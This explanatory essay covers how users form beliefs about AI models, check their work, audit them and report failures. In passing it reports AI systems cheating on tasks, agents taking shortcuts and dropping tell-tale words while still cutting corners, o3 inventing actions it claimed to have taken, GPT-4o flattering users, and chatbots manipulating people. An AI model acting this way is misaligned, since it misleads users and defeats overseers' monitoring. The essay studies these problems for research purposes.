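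The Llama endpoint called itself Gemma 4 when asked its name. That would be weak evidence by itself, but the billing also supported it. Companies charge by the token, a short piece of text, and different models divide text into tokens differently. On three test messages, the endpoint's charges matched Gemma 4's token counts exactly and did not match Llama's. The provider replied that it was running Meta's official release, but it did not address the token counts. Six days after Parikh wrote to the provider, OpenRouter no longer listed the endpoint.

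OpenRouter normally chooses the provider, and on the day of the audit four of ten ordinary requests for Llama 4 Maverick came back with Gemma's token counts. To a user, this could have looked like one inconsistent model. A developer who thought Maverick was behaving like two different models would have been right, but might well have wrongly blamed Meta.

Most suspicions of a swap would still have been wrong, since 92 of the 96 endpoints passed. But 18 of those 92 gave answers that differed detectably from those of other providers running the same model. One cause was the reasoning setting, which lets a model work through a problem before it replies. DeepSeek V4 Flash nearly always reasoned first at 11 of its 15 endpoints and never did at three. Developers using DeepSeek V4 Flash through different providers could therefore disagree about its quality.

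Even direct access to a model can include a hidden harness. A one-line question to Grok 4.7 was billed as 1,247 tokens, compared with 12 for GPT-4o. Almost all of the difference was text the user had not written and could not see. Parikh couldn't tell whether the model's maker or OpenRouter had added it.

Identifying a model by its favourite answers is a poor way to detect falling quality. Fourteen models gave the same favourite answers on 89% of questions weeks or months later, which suggests that nobody had replaced them. But a model could keep naming the same bird and poet while a fault elsewhere made its code worse, as in the Claude episodes of 2025 and 2026. The method also works only with models it has profiles for, so it would label a new model as the known one it most resembles. Someone using an ordinary chat app, with its own instructions and stored memories, would find it harder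 to identify the model than an auditor who sends each question alone.

### Tips, threats and warnings

Users also hold beliefs about their own influence on a model. They swap tricks such as promising it a tip or threatening it, and in 2025 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said models tend to do better under threat. In *Prompting Science Report 3*, Lennart Meincke, Ethan Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested both tricks on difficult questions from two standard benchmarks. Neither trick generally made a significant difference to a model's overall score.

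On individual questions, the same changes in wording could raise or lower a model's accuracy considerably, and the researchers found no way to know in advance which would happen. This may be why people still believe that threats improve answers. Someone who adds a threat after a bad answer and then gets a good one may credit the threat, without knowing what the model would have answered if asked again politely, or how often threats make good answers worse.

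Plain instructions can change a model's behavior substantially, but not always in the intended direction. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested warnings against cheating on 22 models. The strictest warning cut the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but warnings increased cheating in four of the models.

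## How beliefs decide what gets checked

Checking an AI system's work takes time, so people look where they expect mistakes and skim or skip the rest. For example, a bookkeeper who expects AI systems to make things up compares every figure on her assistant's list with an invoice, but doesn't notice that the list is missing a month. Similarly, some participants in Chen and colleagues' experiment seem to have watched for contradictions, which can't reveal a wrong answer that is consistent.

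The bookkeeper's checks then seem to confirm her theory. Suppose that over a year the assistant invents ten figures and leaves out ten invoices. She catches all the invented figures and none of the omissions, so every mistake she records is an invented figure. Given that evidence, she reasonably keeps checking the same way. She will learn about the omissions only by accident, perhaps when her total does not match a bank statement.

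### Learning where an AI makes mistakes

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) used a game to study how people learn where an AI system goes wrong. Workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, decided whether objects on an imaginary assembly line were defective. An AI system recommended an answer for each object. Players who accepted the answer earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. They could instead press a "compute" button, which always gave the correct answer but earned nothing.

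If a player thinks Marvin is right with probability $p$, accepting pays on average when

$$4p - 16(1-p) > 0$$

which means when $p$ is above 80%. The threshold in Vafa and colleagues' score is the same if a mistake counts four times as much as a right answer. The correct labels were random, so players could not get better at spotting defects themselves. They could do well only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong.

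In one worker's game, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. The worker lost money on a small red circle and began to override Marvin on those. She kept accepting its answers about small blue circles, lost money several more times, and learned to override those too. After one more mistake on a red circle, she realised that the colour did not matter. She made far fewer mistakes after round 45.

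Most players improved with practice. They earned less when Marvin's mistakes followed a two-part rule, such as red squares and small circles, than when they followed a one-part rule. Earnings also tended to fall as players had more features to consider. Irregular mistakes were harder to learn. When Marvin erred on most but not all of the objects covered by the rule, and on no others, more players chose the better action as the game went on. When Marvin also got 15% of the other objects wrong, the share who chose the better action stayed close to half. This may be partly because accepting Marvin's answers about those other objects earned only one cent on average, a gain that a few unlucky losses could easily hide.

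Each version of the game had 25 players. Bansal and colleagues excluded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who were not trying, so the results describe the better players. Seven years later, *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) still found little research comparing how different patterns of mistakes affect people who work with AI.

The game also showed players their earnings after every round, whereas a person who accepts a wrong answer from a chatbot may never find out that it was wrong. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), people became much better within 50 trials at judging how reliable an AI system's confidence was. They learned most from the most informative errors, but people can learn this way only from errors they discover.

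### Updates that move the mistakes

When a developer updates a system, what users have learned about its mistakes can become wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a 150-round game in which the accuracy of an AI system called Marvin rose from 80% to 85% halfway through. For some players, the updated Marvin made no new mistakes. If it had been wrong about blue squares, for example, it might now be wrong only about small blue squares. These players earned more than players whose Marvin never changed. For others, the updated Marvin was wrong about objects that the old one had got right. These players had to learn a new pattern of mistakes, so they earned less than they would have with the less accurate Marvin.

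The paper gives the example of a doctor who uses software to predict which patients will have to return to hospital. After a year, she has learned to trust its predictions about elderly patients. The developer then raises its accuracy from 95% to 98%, but the new version makes mistakes about elderly patients. Suppose she sees 1,000 patients, and the old version's 50 mistakes all concern younger ones, whom she checks closely enough to catch every mistake. If the new version's 20 mistakes all concern elderly patients, she catches none of them, so she makes 20 wrong decisions with the new version and none with the old one.

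Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves correct answers with a compatibility score:

$$C = \frac{\text{cases that both versions get right}}{\text{cases that the old version gets right}}$$

The doctor's update scores 930/950, or about 98%. An update with a high score can still be unsafe, because the few new mistakes may all fall where the doctor doesn't check. Her update fails a stricter standard that Bansal and colleagues also define, which requires the new version to be right wherever the old one was right and the user trusted it.

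The researchers also retrained simple models that predicted reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, using 5,000 examples instead of 200. Performance rose in all six comparisons, but the new versions were right on only 40% to 76% of the cases the old versions had got right. Penalizing new mistakes during training raised that share, at first with little loss of performance. Such a large increase in training data is an extreme update, so these figures are a poor guide to how much a commercial product changes between versions.

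People may also fail to notice that an update has made a system worse. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied 280 people who corrected the moves of a software agent as it collected coloured balls and avoided lava on a grid. After each round, the software proposed a new version of the agent that matched the corrections more closely. Most participants watched the old and new versions side by side and chose which to keep. They knew that an update could make the agent worse.

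When an update was harmful overall, people who watched both versions play on the board they had just corrected made the right choice 42.0% of the time. People who watched a board where the two versions' scores differed most were right 72.7% of the time, though they were no more satisfied with the demonstration. Solomon and colleagues attribute the low figure to a habit of assuming that feedback helps. The choice of board could also explain it. In a group that received every update automatically, 74% of updates improved play on the corrected board but only 65% improved play across all boards, so people who checked only the corrected board were looking where an update was more likely to seem good.

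A chatbot company would struggle to copy the more successful demonstration, because choosing the most revealing board required an exact score for each version, and nobody has such a score for everything people do with a chatbot.

*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that the problem is worst for people who already know a system and feel confident about it. Some may assume the latest version must be better. Even people who revise their beliefs may not act on the new ones. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes feedback that does not change a belief, feedback that changes it too little, and feedback that changes the belief but not how much the person relies on the AI. A company that asks users only whether they trust a new version could not detect that last problem.

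### Telling people where a model fails

Developers know some of their models' weak spots and could tell users about them. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tried this with 225 people, who had to spot fake hotel reviews, label satellite images or identify birds. Some worked alone, some saw an AI system's answers, and others saw the answers with warnings about the types of case the AI handled badly, such as a note that it was right in only 20% of such cases.

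Everyone who had the AI's help was told that it was 90% accurate. Its actual accuracy was 73%. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, but on only 2 of 5 in one group of cases where it was weak and 1 of 5 in another.

On the reviews and the birds, people who had both the AI's answers and the warnings did better than people working alone. They did no better on the satellite images, which people could already label about 90% correctly. With the birds, the warnings helped people correct the AI when it confused two kinds of woodpecker. People who saw its answers without a warning did worse on these woodpeckers than people who had no AI.

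In the review task, the warnings had no detectable effect on the cases that carried them. People who knew the AI was unreliable may still have been unable to tell a fake review from a real one. The improvement came from the cases without warnings, where people relied more on the AI.

People seem to have treated the absence of a warning as a sign that an answer was safe. They were right to do so here, because the AI was 95% accurate on cases without warnings. But a real developer's list of weak spots is likely to be incomplete, so the same habit would lead people to check least where the developer has not yet found a fault.

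The evidence that the warnings themselves helped is limited. Each group had only 25 people, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between those who saw warnings and those who saw only the AI's answers. The warnings also had no detectable effect on how much people said they trusted the AI, so a survey about trust would not have shown any change in how they used it.

### Believing that a chatbot has run the code

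People also skip checks that they think a product has already done. A programmer who believes that a chatbot has tested her program has less reason to test it herself. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Alves and colleagues (2025) looked for such beliefs in 500 randomly chosen conversations about Python programming. The conversations took place in 2023 and 2024 with a public chatbot. It could not search the web, run code or remember earlier conversations, so a request to do any of these could be a sign of a false belief.

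In 50 conversations, at least two researchers saw such a sign. The table shows the most common signs, and a conversation could contain more than one.

| What the user seemed to expect | Conversations |
|---|---|
| The chatbot can open a link or knows how a website is built | 20 |
| It can find errors that appear only when a program runs | 14 |
| It can evaluate algebra | 7 |
| It can run a program | 4 |
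| It remembers an earlier conversation | 4 |
| It can produce images or other output besides text | 3 |

One user gave the chatbot a link to a collection of images and asked for a program to detect fractures in them. The chatbot wrote one without seeing how the collection was arranged. Another user told it to run some code and check the result for the input 5.

O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier research in which some programmers checked code only by asking the model to explain it, and others did not check at all, especially if they were confident in the model. The team also collected stories from colleagues. One believed that uploading a file to a chatbot would stop it from making things up about the file's contents. In another story, a chatbot told a user that a task would take several weeks, and the user came back weeks later to ask about its progress.

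These beliefs plausibly lead to too little checking, but the conversations can't show this because they don't record what people did with the code afterwards. The labels are also uncertain. When three more members of the team labelled a sample, their agreement with the original labels was between 0.43 and 0.50, on a scale where 0.8 counts as strong. A person who asks a chatbot to remove all errors may think it can run the program, or may just hope the request produces better code. Users often pasted in error messages, which suggests they did not expect the chatbot to generate these itself.

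Many products can now search the web and run code, so a belief that was false about this chatbot may be true of another. A user still needs to know whether the product used a tool on a particular occasion, and the model's own account is poor evidence. O'Brien and colleagues quote an analysis that found OpenAI's o3 frequently made up actions it claimed to have taken. A programmer can check more reliably by looking for a record of the test run or running the test herself.

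### Automatic approval and interruption

People who use agents, AI systems that take actions such as editing files, also have to decide when to check what the agent is doing. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users can turn on automatic approval instead, and they can interrupt Claude while it works.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that full automatic approval and interruptions both become more common as users gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people who had reached 750. New users interrupted Claude in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between a user's messages), and more experienced users in about 9%.

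Anthropic interprets this as experienced users switching from approving every step to watching for signs of trouble. That would be better judgement than approving a long series of requests without reading them. But people who approve each action can refuse a bad one without interrupting, so some of the rise in interruptions may follow from automatic approval. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and that some people may only be changing a default setting they never liked. Those who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the tool more from the start than those who gave up.

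Good judgement and complacency can produce the same interruption rate. Suppose ten of every 100 turns go wrong and two users each interrupt nine of the 100. One stops nine of the ten bad turns, while the other interrupts at random and stops about one on average.

The reasons for interruptions don't settle the question either. Claude classified 32% of interruptions as users supplying missing technical context or corrections, and 17% as users responding to Claude being slow, stuck or doing too much. Some people interrupted because they already had enough help. Intervening less can also be reasonable when a tool improves. In late 2025, Anthropic staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

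Researchers could test users' judgement by planting known mistakes in sessions and recording who catches them. They would need to include mistakes that users do not expect, because an experienced developer may quickly stop an agent that is repeating the same steps but still miss that it has deleted a test.

### Interrupting an agent at the word "pragmatic"

Some developers use software to monitor their agents. In April 2026, during a dispute on the programmers' forum Hacker News about whether Claude Code had got worse, one developer described a program that monitors agents' visible reasoning, the text a model produces while working on a problem. When the word "pragmatic" appears, the program stops the agent and prompts it to make the correct fix instead. It also reacts to "pre-existing issue", because the developer believes the issue never existed before the agent's changes. Another developer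 treated "simplest fix" as a signal to stop the agent at once, and a third published a script that detects a list of phrases.

The "pragmatic" rule depends on an operational folk theory that the model's reasoning shows when it is about to take a shortcut, that the word "pragmatic" is a sign of one, and that ordering the model to do the job properly leads to better code. In every failure the developer had seen, the reasoning had hinted at the cause. But someone who looks back from a failure will often find a hint, and this doesn't show how often the same hint comes before good work. Another participant had many times seen Claude write confused reasoning and then do the right thing.

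The developer may not be reading the model's own words, either. Boris, a Claude Code team member who posts as bcherny, explained that the product now hid reasoning by default but let users choose to see summaries of it. If the program reads a summary, the word "pragmatic" may appear only in that summary and not in the model's reasoning. A change in how Anthropic produces summaries could then stop the rule from working even if the agent behaved as before.

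A developer can easily test the belief that issues are never pre-existing by running the failing test on a copy of the code from before the agent changed anything. If the test fails there too, the issue was pre-existing, and one such case disproves the belief.

To test the "pragmatic" rule, the developer could have the program record the word without interrupting, then ask someone who has not seen the reasoning to judge the finished code. Suppose that 200 tasks gave these results:

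| | Shortcut | Sound fix | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pragmatic" appeared | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| "Pragmatic" did not appear | 50 | 110 | 160 |

The word would be a useful warning, because 75% of the tasks in which it appeared ended in a shortcut, compared with 31% of the others. But a developer who checked only the tasks with the word would find a shortcut in three out of four of them and miss 50 of the 80 shortcuts overall.

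It is hard to tell whether interrupting helps, because the program interrupts every time the word appears and the developer never sees what the agent would have done otherwise. If the program interrupted at random half the time, the developer could compare the code. The order to find a correct fix may also cause problems. One participant in the discussion worried that instructions against simple fixes would push the model towards needlessly complicated ones.

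An agent might also stop using the word but keep taking the shortcuts. Google reported in October 2026 that when a model openly discussed fewer shortcuts, that did not mean it took fewer.

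## Which failures users notice, whom they blame and what they report

A failure that one person misses may be obvious to someone else. Companies look for failures with expert audits, in which specialists give a system many inputs and study the outputs. Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022), in *End-User Audits*, point out that such audits can only cover what the experts think to test. Users encounter the system in situations that the experts don't examine.

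*Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-known case in which users discovered that a Google Images search for "unprofessional hairstyles" brought up mostly photos of Black women, unlike a search for "professional hairstyles". An expert could have run both searches in a minute, but would first have had to think of checking hairstyles. Other failures appear only when people use a product in a way its makers did not expect.

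Researchers use the term "everyday algorithm auditing" for people finding and investigating a system's harmful behaviour in the course of using it. An audit is user-driven if ordinary users start it and carry it out. A full audit goes from a first suspicion through publicity and testing to some remedy, but some audits skip a stage or stop early.

### From one photo to a public test

Twitter used to crop photos automatically to make all previews the same size. On September 18, 2020, a PhD student named Colin Madland posted a picture of himself with a Black colleague, and the preview favoured Madland's face. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (Li, Kingsley and colleagues, 2023) describes how other users turned his observation into a test.

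One innocent explanation was that the software kept the same side of every picture. But when Madland flipped the image and changed the order, the preview still favoured him. Other users then made images of Barack Obama and Senator Mitch McConnell with so much white space between them that a preview could show only one face. The preview seemed to favour McConnell whichever man was at the top.

Swapping the positions ruled out the first explanation, but a single pair of faces could not show that skin colour was the reason, because two photographs may also differ in lighting, expression and background. Users therefore tried the same layout with other faces, and some posted counterexamples. Software that chose at random would pick the lighter face in all of ten different pairs only about once in a thousand tries. But that calculation does not hold if people post only their most striking results.

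Twitter explained on October 1 that its algorithm looked for the parts of a picture that people were most likely to look at. Users could not have learned this from their tests, but they could show that something was wrong without knowing it. The company apologized, and in May 2021 it removed the algorithm. Researchers later measured how differently it had treated racial and gender groups.

The case was unusually easy for users to investigate because anyone could run the test for free, and each result fitted in one picture that other people could check. Chatbot faults are harder to confirm because an answer may depend on the wording, the earlier conversation, stored memories and chance. If a second user can't reproduce a fault, the first may still have been right.

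### Tweets that test and tweets that spread the word

Li and colleagues collected 17,984 tweets about Twitter's cropping and three other cases. ImageNet Roulette was an art project that showed the often offensive labels a computer vision system gave to people's photos. Portrait AI was an app that redrew photos as paintings and often made non-white people look white. Apple Card is a credit card whose limits were often much higher for husbands than for their wives.

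Li and colleagues classified 1,800 tweets by hand and trained software to classify the rest. The tweets played five roles: hypothesizing (proposing a cause), evidence collection (supplying evidence for or against a proposed cause), amplification (passing the news on), contextualization (connecting it to wider social or technical problems) and escalation (mainly expressing emotion, such as outrage). They argue that amplification and escalation did most to bring a response from companies and governments.

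Thousands of angry tweets make a fault hard for a company to ignore, even though they don't help engineers find it. At least three of the four cases led to some change. But the researchers chose highly visible cases, so they could not compare them with careful investigations that nobody shared. If they are right about the effect of publicity, a fault that annoys people with many followers will probably get fixed sooner than an equally serious one that affects a few people with no followers.

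Users can also go public as a last resort. YouTube creators who suspected the site of cutting off advertising income from LGBTQ videos raised the issue on Twitter after the company did not respond to them.

### Where people look for harm

DeVos and colleagues studied how people decide where to look for harmful behaviour in online systems. They asked 23 people to search Google Images for harmful results while thinking aloud, then to keep a two-week diary of harmful behaviour in any online system. Twenty-two people submitted 160 diary reports. They had come across 74 of the problems in everyday use and found the other 86 by searching.

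Participants' own experiences often shaped what they searched for and noticed. A plus-size participant noticed that pictures of a "group of people" left out larger bodies. The same participant searched for "gamer" after talking with a partner about how few women are in the video game community. Eighteen participants mentioned folk theories about why algorithms behave as they do. One thought that Google has no control over what people see, and another suspected that other users' searches had pushed certain images to the top. Someone who holds either theory can find a result harmful and still see no reason to complain to Google.

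The same search could also lead to opposite judgements. After looking up "beautiful woman", one participant thought that every race was represented, while another saw nobody with a different skin tone. Google may have shown them different pictures, or they may have disagreed about what counts as diverse. One participant said that a page of white male professors would be fair if most professors are white men. Seven people treated the results as evidence about the world. One of them saw mostly women in the pictures for an occupation and concluded that it must be a women's field. People who reason this way are unlikely to notice when search results misrepresent the world.

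Google Images shows its results in a grid, which makes patterns easier to see. Even so, one participant realized that nearly all the weddings on the page were Western only after spotting one that wasn't. Chatbots usually give one answer at a time, so someone who asks for a story about a nurse and gets a female nurse can't tell from that story whether the chatbot makes every nurse a woman.

Only 77 of the 160 reports described a problem as both harmful and caused by an algorithm. This is not a fair measure of the reports a company would get, because DeVos and colleagues had invited uncertain cases and paid $5 for each of the first six, but it shows that such reports can need a lot of sorting. Participants who examined one another's reports in workshops asked for missing details that an engineer would also need, such as whether the person had personalized advertising switched on or had often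 searched for similar things.

### What companies can do with the findings

Deng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, interviewed 12 people from nine technology companies who had tried involving users in testing AI products. The interviewees hoped users would find problems their teams had overlooked and explain how a problem felt to the people it affected. They also wanted evidence to help them argue for fairness work inside their companies, so a report could be useful to them even if it did not reveal a cause.

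The interviewees had trouble turning the reports into improvements. A team with many judgements is tempted to count votes, which can hide harm to a small group. Suppose 100 people assess a chatbot's joke, and only the eight who belong to the group it mocks find it harmful. The joke passes by 92 votes to 8. Counting each group separately would reveal the problem, but the company would have to ask people which groups they belong to, and the interviewees already had privacy and legal worries about involving users. They also mentioned the risk of bad publicity. Guiding users was difficult too, because users who are told exactly what to look for may miss the same problems the team missed.

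Researchers have built tools to make users' findings easier to act on. With Lam and colleagues' IndieLabel, a person labels a small sample of texts and the software estimates how she would label the rest. She can then look for where a model's judgement differs from hers in a large collection without reading all of it. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for auditing image generators in which people explore and report problems, then discuss and verify what others have found. Professionals who saw the reports considered them good enough to act on.

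More recently, *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) tested giving auditors AI assistants. In the study, 71 people tried to make a shopping chatbot misbehave, with and without AI help. One assistant suggested things to try, another flagged possible failures and a third drafted the report. With the assistants, people's average success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and they tried a broader range of attacks. But they often accepted the assistants' assessments and drafts with little change, and the suggestions sometimes narrowed what they tried next.

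That result is worrying if the value of user audits lies in their variety. If every auditor gets ideas from the same model, a hundred reports may cover only the kinds of failure that model suggests. The four professionals who reviewed the results seem to have been aware of this kind of problem. They wanted to know what the auditors had and had not covered, how to reproduce each failure, and how well the AI assistants worked.

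### Recognizing manipulation and deciding whom to blame

People who notice a problem still have to decide who is responsible. *The Siren Song of LLMs* describes interviews with 34 regular chatbot users, all under 30, about 11 invented conversations based on real incidents. For each conversation, the participants read a manipulative reply and a neutral one, without knowing which was which, and said whether either felt manipulative or deceptive. The table shows the results for six of the conversations.

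| What the chatbot did | People who recognized manipulation, out of 34 |
|---|---|
| Turned a role-play with a 14-year-old sexual | 31 |
| Recommended particular products without being asked | 31 |
| Posed as a licensed counsellor | 29 |
| Gave a needlessly long answer | 19 |
| Flattered the user | 17 |
| Summarized an article from behind a paywall | 15 |

People most often missed behaviours that could pass for good service. Compliments and long answers seemed normal because people expected a chatbot to be polite and thorough. Some focused on whether the chatbot had answered the question. Others trusted the chatbot over themselves, including a woman who said she would have believed its claim that she was in the top 1–2% for intelligence. People who rated their own knowledge of AI highly did not clearly notice more. The interviewer's question also alerted everyone, so people would probably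 notice less in everyday use.

Blame varied with the kind of manipulation. When the chatbot posed as a counsellor, 22 people blamed the company, eight the model and two the user. When it gave references it had probably made up, 13 blamed the model, 11 the company and two the user. People may have seen a false licence number as something the company chose or allowed, and a false reference as a malfunction. Six people blamed the user for being taken in by flattery.

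The researchers connect these judgements to participants' folk theories, which they say affect both what people recognize and whether they blame the model, its designers or themselves. Some participants thought the model was trying to persuade them, and some insisted that it only predicted text. Others said it had no inner life but still described it as caring or disappointed. A user who thinks the model has motives can easily blame it. One who thinks it only predicts text may be harder to persuade, but she may also overlook manipulation because she sees nobody who could be manipulating her.

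This account is plausible, but it is the researchers' interpretation of what participants said. The researchers did not count how many people holding each theory blamed each party, and participants may have formed their theories after assigning blame, as with the #RIPTwitter complaints. Participants were also judging conversations they had not taken part in, and nobody measured whether they would report one.

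Many users might not have reported the behaviour. Some liked it even after recognizing it, and one described flattery as manipulation, "just not in a bad way". Others thought the only thing a user could do was stop using the product. A few could not decide whom to blame, or blamed nobody.

### Why people who blame their own prompt stay silent

A bookkeeper who thinks she worded her request badly sees nothing to report. She blames her instruction rather than the product, and thinks only she can improve that instruction. Rewording it takes a few seconds, while a report takes longer and may never get an answer.

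Rewording also tends to confirm her theory. Suppose her assistant fails at a task 30% of the time however she phrases it. After any failure, her next attempt has a 70% chance of succeeding, and if it succeeds, she will probably credit the new wording. She could test this by sending the original request several more times and comparing the results, but few people want to repeat a request that has just failed when they have one that seems better.

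A user who blames a bad answer on her own vague request will sometimes be right. Her report could still help the company, which might want to change the product if thousands of people phrase the same request in the same way and it fails.

Users who blame the model may also leave a failure unreported. A person who believes that language models simply make things up will not think a made-up reference is worth reporting. She will write to the company only if she believes that the behaviour is a fault and that somebody there can fix it.

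### What people complain about in public

People who never write to a company may still complain to other users. For *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) collected 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots, written between November 2022 and June 2025. A language model sorted the problems into seven categories from a risk framework published by NIST, the US standards institute. Its choices matched the researchers' for 87% of a test sample of 200. The table compares the 32,302 problems the model found with those the researchers took from system-centred research, which studies the technology more than people's experience of it.

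| Category | Share of users' reports | What users described | What system-centred research covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | 58.4% | Made-up references, inconsistent answers, misunderstood requests | Invented facts and deliberate disinformation |
| Accountable and transparent | 16.4% | Unpredictable costs, confusing apps, unanswered feedback | Models that cannot fully account for what they know or how they reason |
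| Secure and resilient | 9.3% | Interrupted service, safeguards that were easy to get around | Attacks on models and criminal misuse |
| Safe | 6.4% | Dangerous advice, emotional dependence | Toxic content |
| Fair | 4.5% | Hurtful assumptions, classmates who cheat | Bias over race, gender and religion |
| Privacy | 3.9% | Losing chat history after opting out of training | Leaks of training data |
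| Explainable | 1.2% | Answers without clear reasons, which some people preferred | Methods for showing how a model reached an answer |

Users and researchers often mean different things by the same category. In security, a researcher may study how an attacker could hijack a model, while a user complains that Claude keeps going down. In fairness, researchers look for stereotypes across many outputs, while one person with cancer wrote about a chatbot hinting that a better diet and more exercise could have prevented the disease.

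Li and colleagues did not count how much research addresses each category, so they cannot say how much researchers' priorities differ from users'. The low shares for fairness and privacy do not mean that such failures are rare. A user can look up a reference and find that it does not exist, but to discover that a chatbot gave her worse advice because of her name, she would have to compare her answers with somebody else's. The researchers also collected top-ranking posts, which favours complaints that other Reddit users have too.

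ChatGPT drew more complaints about safety than the overall mix of complaints would predict, Gemini more about privacy, and Claude more about security and interrupted service. These differences may come from both the products and what people expect of each company. In Wang and colleagues' hotel-booking interviews, people worried more about Gemini than ChatGPT even when they imagined their data taking the same route through both. Users who distrust Google with their data may look harder for privacy failures in Gemini and so find more of them.

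Some users of Gemini, Mistral and Claude said the companies had not answered their feedback and support emails. A user who gets no reply may decide that reporting is a waste of time and not report the next failure.

### Two models that fail equally often

These differences can distort a count of reports. In an invented example, models A and B each fail 2,000 times in a month. A's failures, such as missing items in a long list, are hard to see, and its users tend to blame their own prompts. B's failures are obvious, and its users tend to blame the model.

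| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Failures that users notice | 10%, or 200 | 40%, or 800 |
| Noticed failures that users blame on the model | 50%, or 100 | 80%, or 640 |
| Blamed failures that users report | 5%, or 5 | 5%, or 32 |

The number of reports to expect is

$$R = F \times n \times b \times r$$

where $F$ is the number of failures, $n$ the share that users notice, $b$ the share of those that they blame on the model, and $r$ the share of those that they report. B gets more than six times as many reports as A, although both fail equally often and their users are equally willing to report a failure they blame on the model. Even if B failed only 400 times, it would get about six reports, still more than A.

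A company that knows only $R$ can't work out $F$. Comparing a model's reports over time is also unreliable, because users' beliefs can change. If a popular post convinced all of A's users that the model was at fault and not their prompts, reports would double to ten with no extra failures. If A's failures doubled but became half as noticeable, the count would stay at five. Such small numbers also vary by chance from month to month.

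Medicine and aviation also have to work with incomplete reports, but an AI company may hold records of the conversations, which it can examine where its users allow it. If each model handled 100,000 conversations that month and staff checked 1,000 from each at random, they would expect to find about 20 failures in each sample, and the difference between A and B would disappear. However, the staff would have to recognize the failures, and to see that a list of invoices leaves out March, for example, they would have to open the invoices.

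### When many users find more than one expert team

A low rate of reporting matters less if a company only wants to learn that a fault exists, because one good report may be enough. In the invented example, each failure of model A has a 0.25% chance of leading to a report. If $k$ different users meet the same fault and act independently, the chance that at least one of them reports it is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0025)^k$$

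This comes to 22% for 100 users and 92% for 1,000, compared with 50% for an expert team that has an even chance of thinking of the fault. Users with different theories also check different things, so one user may expect a failure that most others overlook. This is the best argument for relying on users, and the Twitter case supports it.

The calculation assumes that every user has some chance of noticing the fault and that these chances are independent. A thousand bookkeepers who look only for invented figures will all overlook a missing month, and adding a thousand more would help very little. Public discussion can make this worse by spreading one theory to everybody. An AI assistant can too, by suggesting the same tests to every auditor.

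Users may also lack the knowledge to recognize a failure. One Reddit user described how ChatGPT, while helping with a bug, suggested turning off a browser protection across a whole website without mentioning the danger. This user recognized the danger, but a beginner would have seen only that the bug was gone. Beginners are probably more likely than experts to ask for such help, so the users who encounter this failure most often may be the least able to report it.

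Users also don't come from every group that a system might harm. Nobody who volunteered for DeVos and colleagues' study called themselves very conservative, and men were underrepresented even though the researchers invited every man who applied. Such a group might find many biases but miss one against conservatives. A fault that affects only a small group may also produce too few reports for anyone to see a pattern.

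Finally, some failures are invisible to any one user. Married couples could see the difference in their Apple Card limits because they could compare two people who shared a household. A single woman with a low limit couldn't make that comparison, and could reasonably have blamed her credit history. An expert could find the difference by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex.

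## How complaints were investigated and fixed at OpenAI and Anthropic

In three cases from 2025 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic accepted that users had noticed a real problem, then published explanations that differed at least partly from the users' own.

### GPT-4o and the flattering update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Users complained that the model had become fawning, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news summary. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

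Anyone could see the symptom in a single conversation, but the cause was harder to guess. Willison suspected ChatGPT's new memory feature, which let it use earlier conversations in its answers.

OpenAI found the main cause in the stage of training where the model writes answers, each answer gets several scores, called reward signals, and OpenAI adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. Willison's theory was partly right, because memory made the flattery worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

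OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The results of the automated tests were generally good, and people seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but nobody had told them to look for sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no automated test for it.

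The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI judged such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback that had helped make the model flattering. If people click thumbs-up when a model flatters them, training on those clicks will push the model towards flattery, and similar clicks in the A/B test will then make the change look like an improvement.

OpenAI trusted the good numbers over the testers' unease and later called this the wrong decision. Willison considered it the company's biggest mistake. The choice was harder than it looks in hindsight, because the testers had not identified a specific fault. OpenAI has not published how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out well, so outsiders can't tell how many good updates the company would have blocked by always trusting its testers.

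OpenAI watched early use and user feedback for two days. On Sunday, April 27, it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. It could do this quickly because it knew which update had caused the problem and still had the previous model, so it did not need to know which part of the update was at fault.

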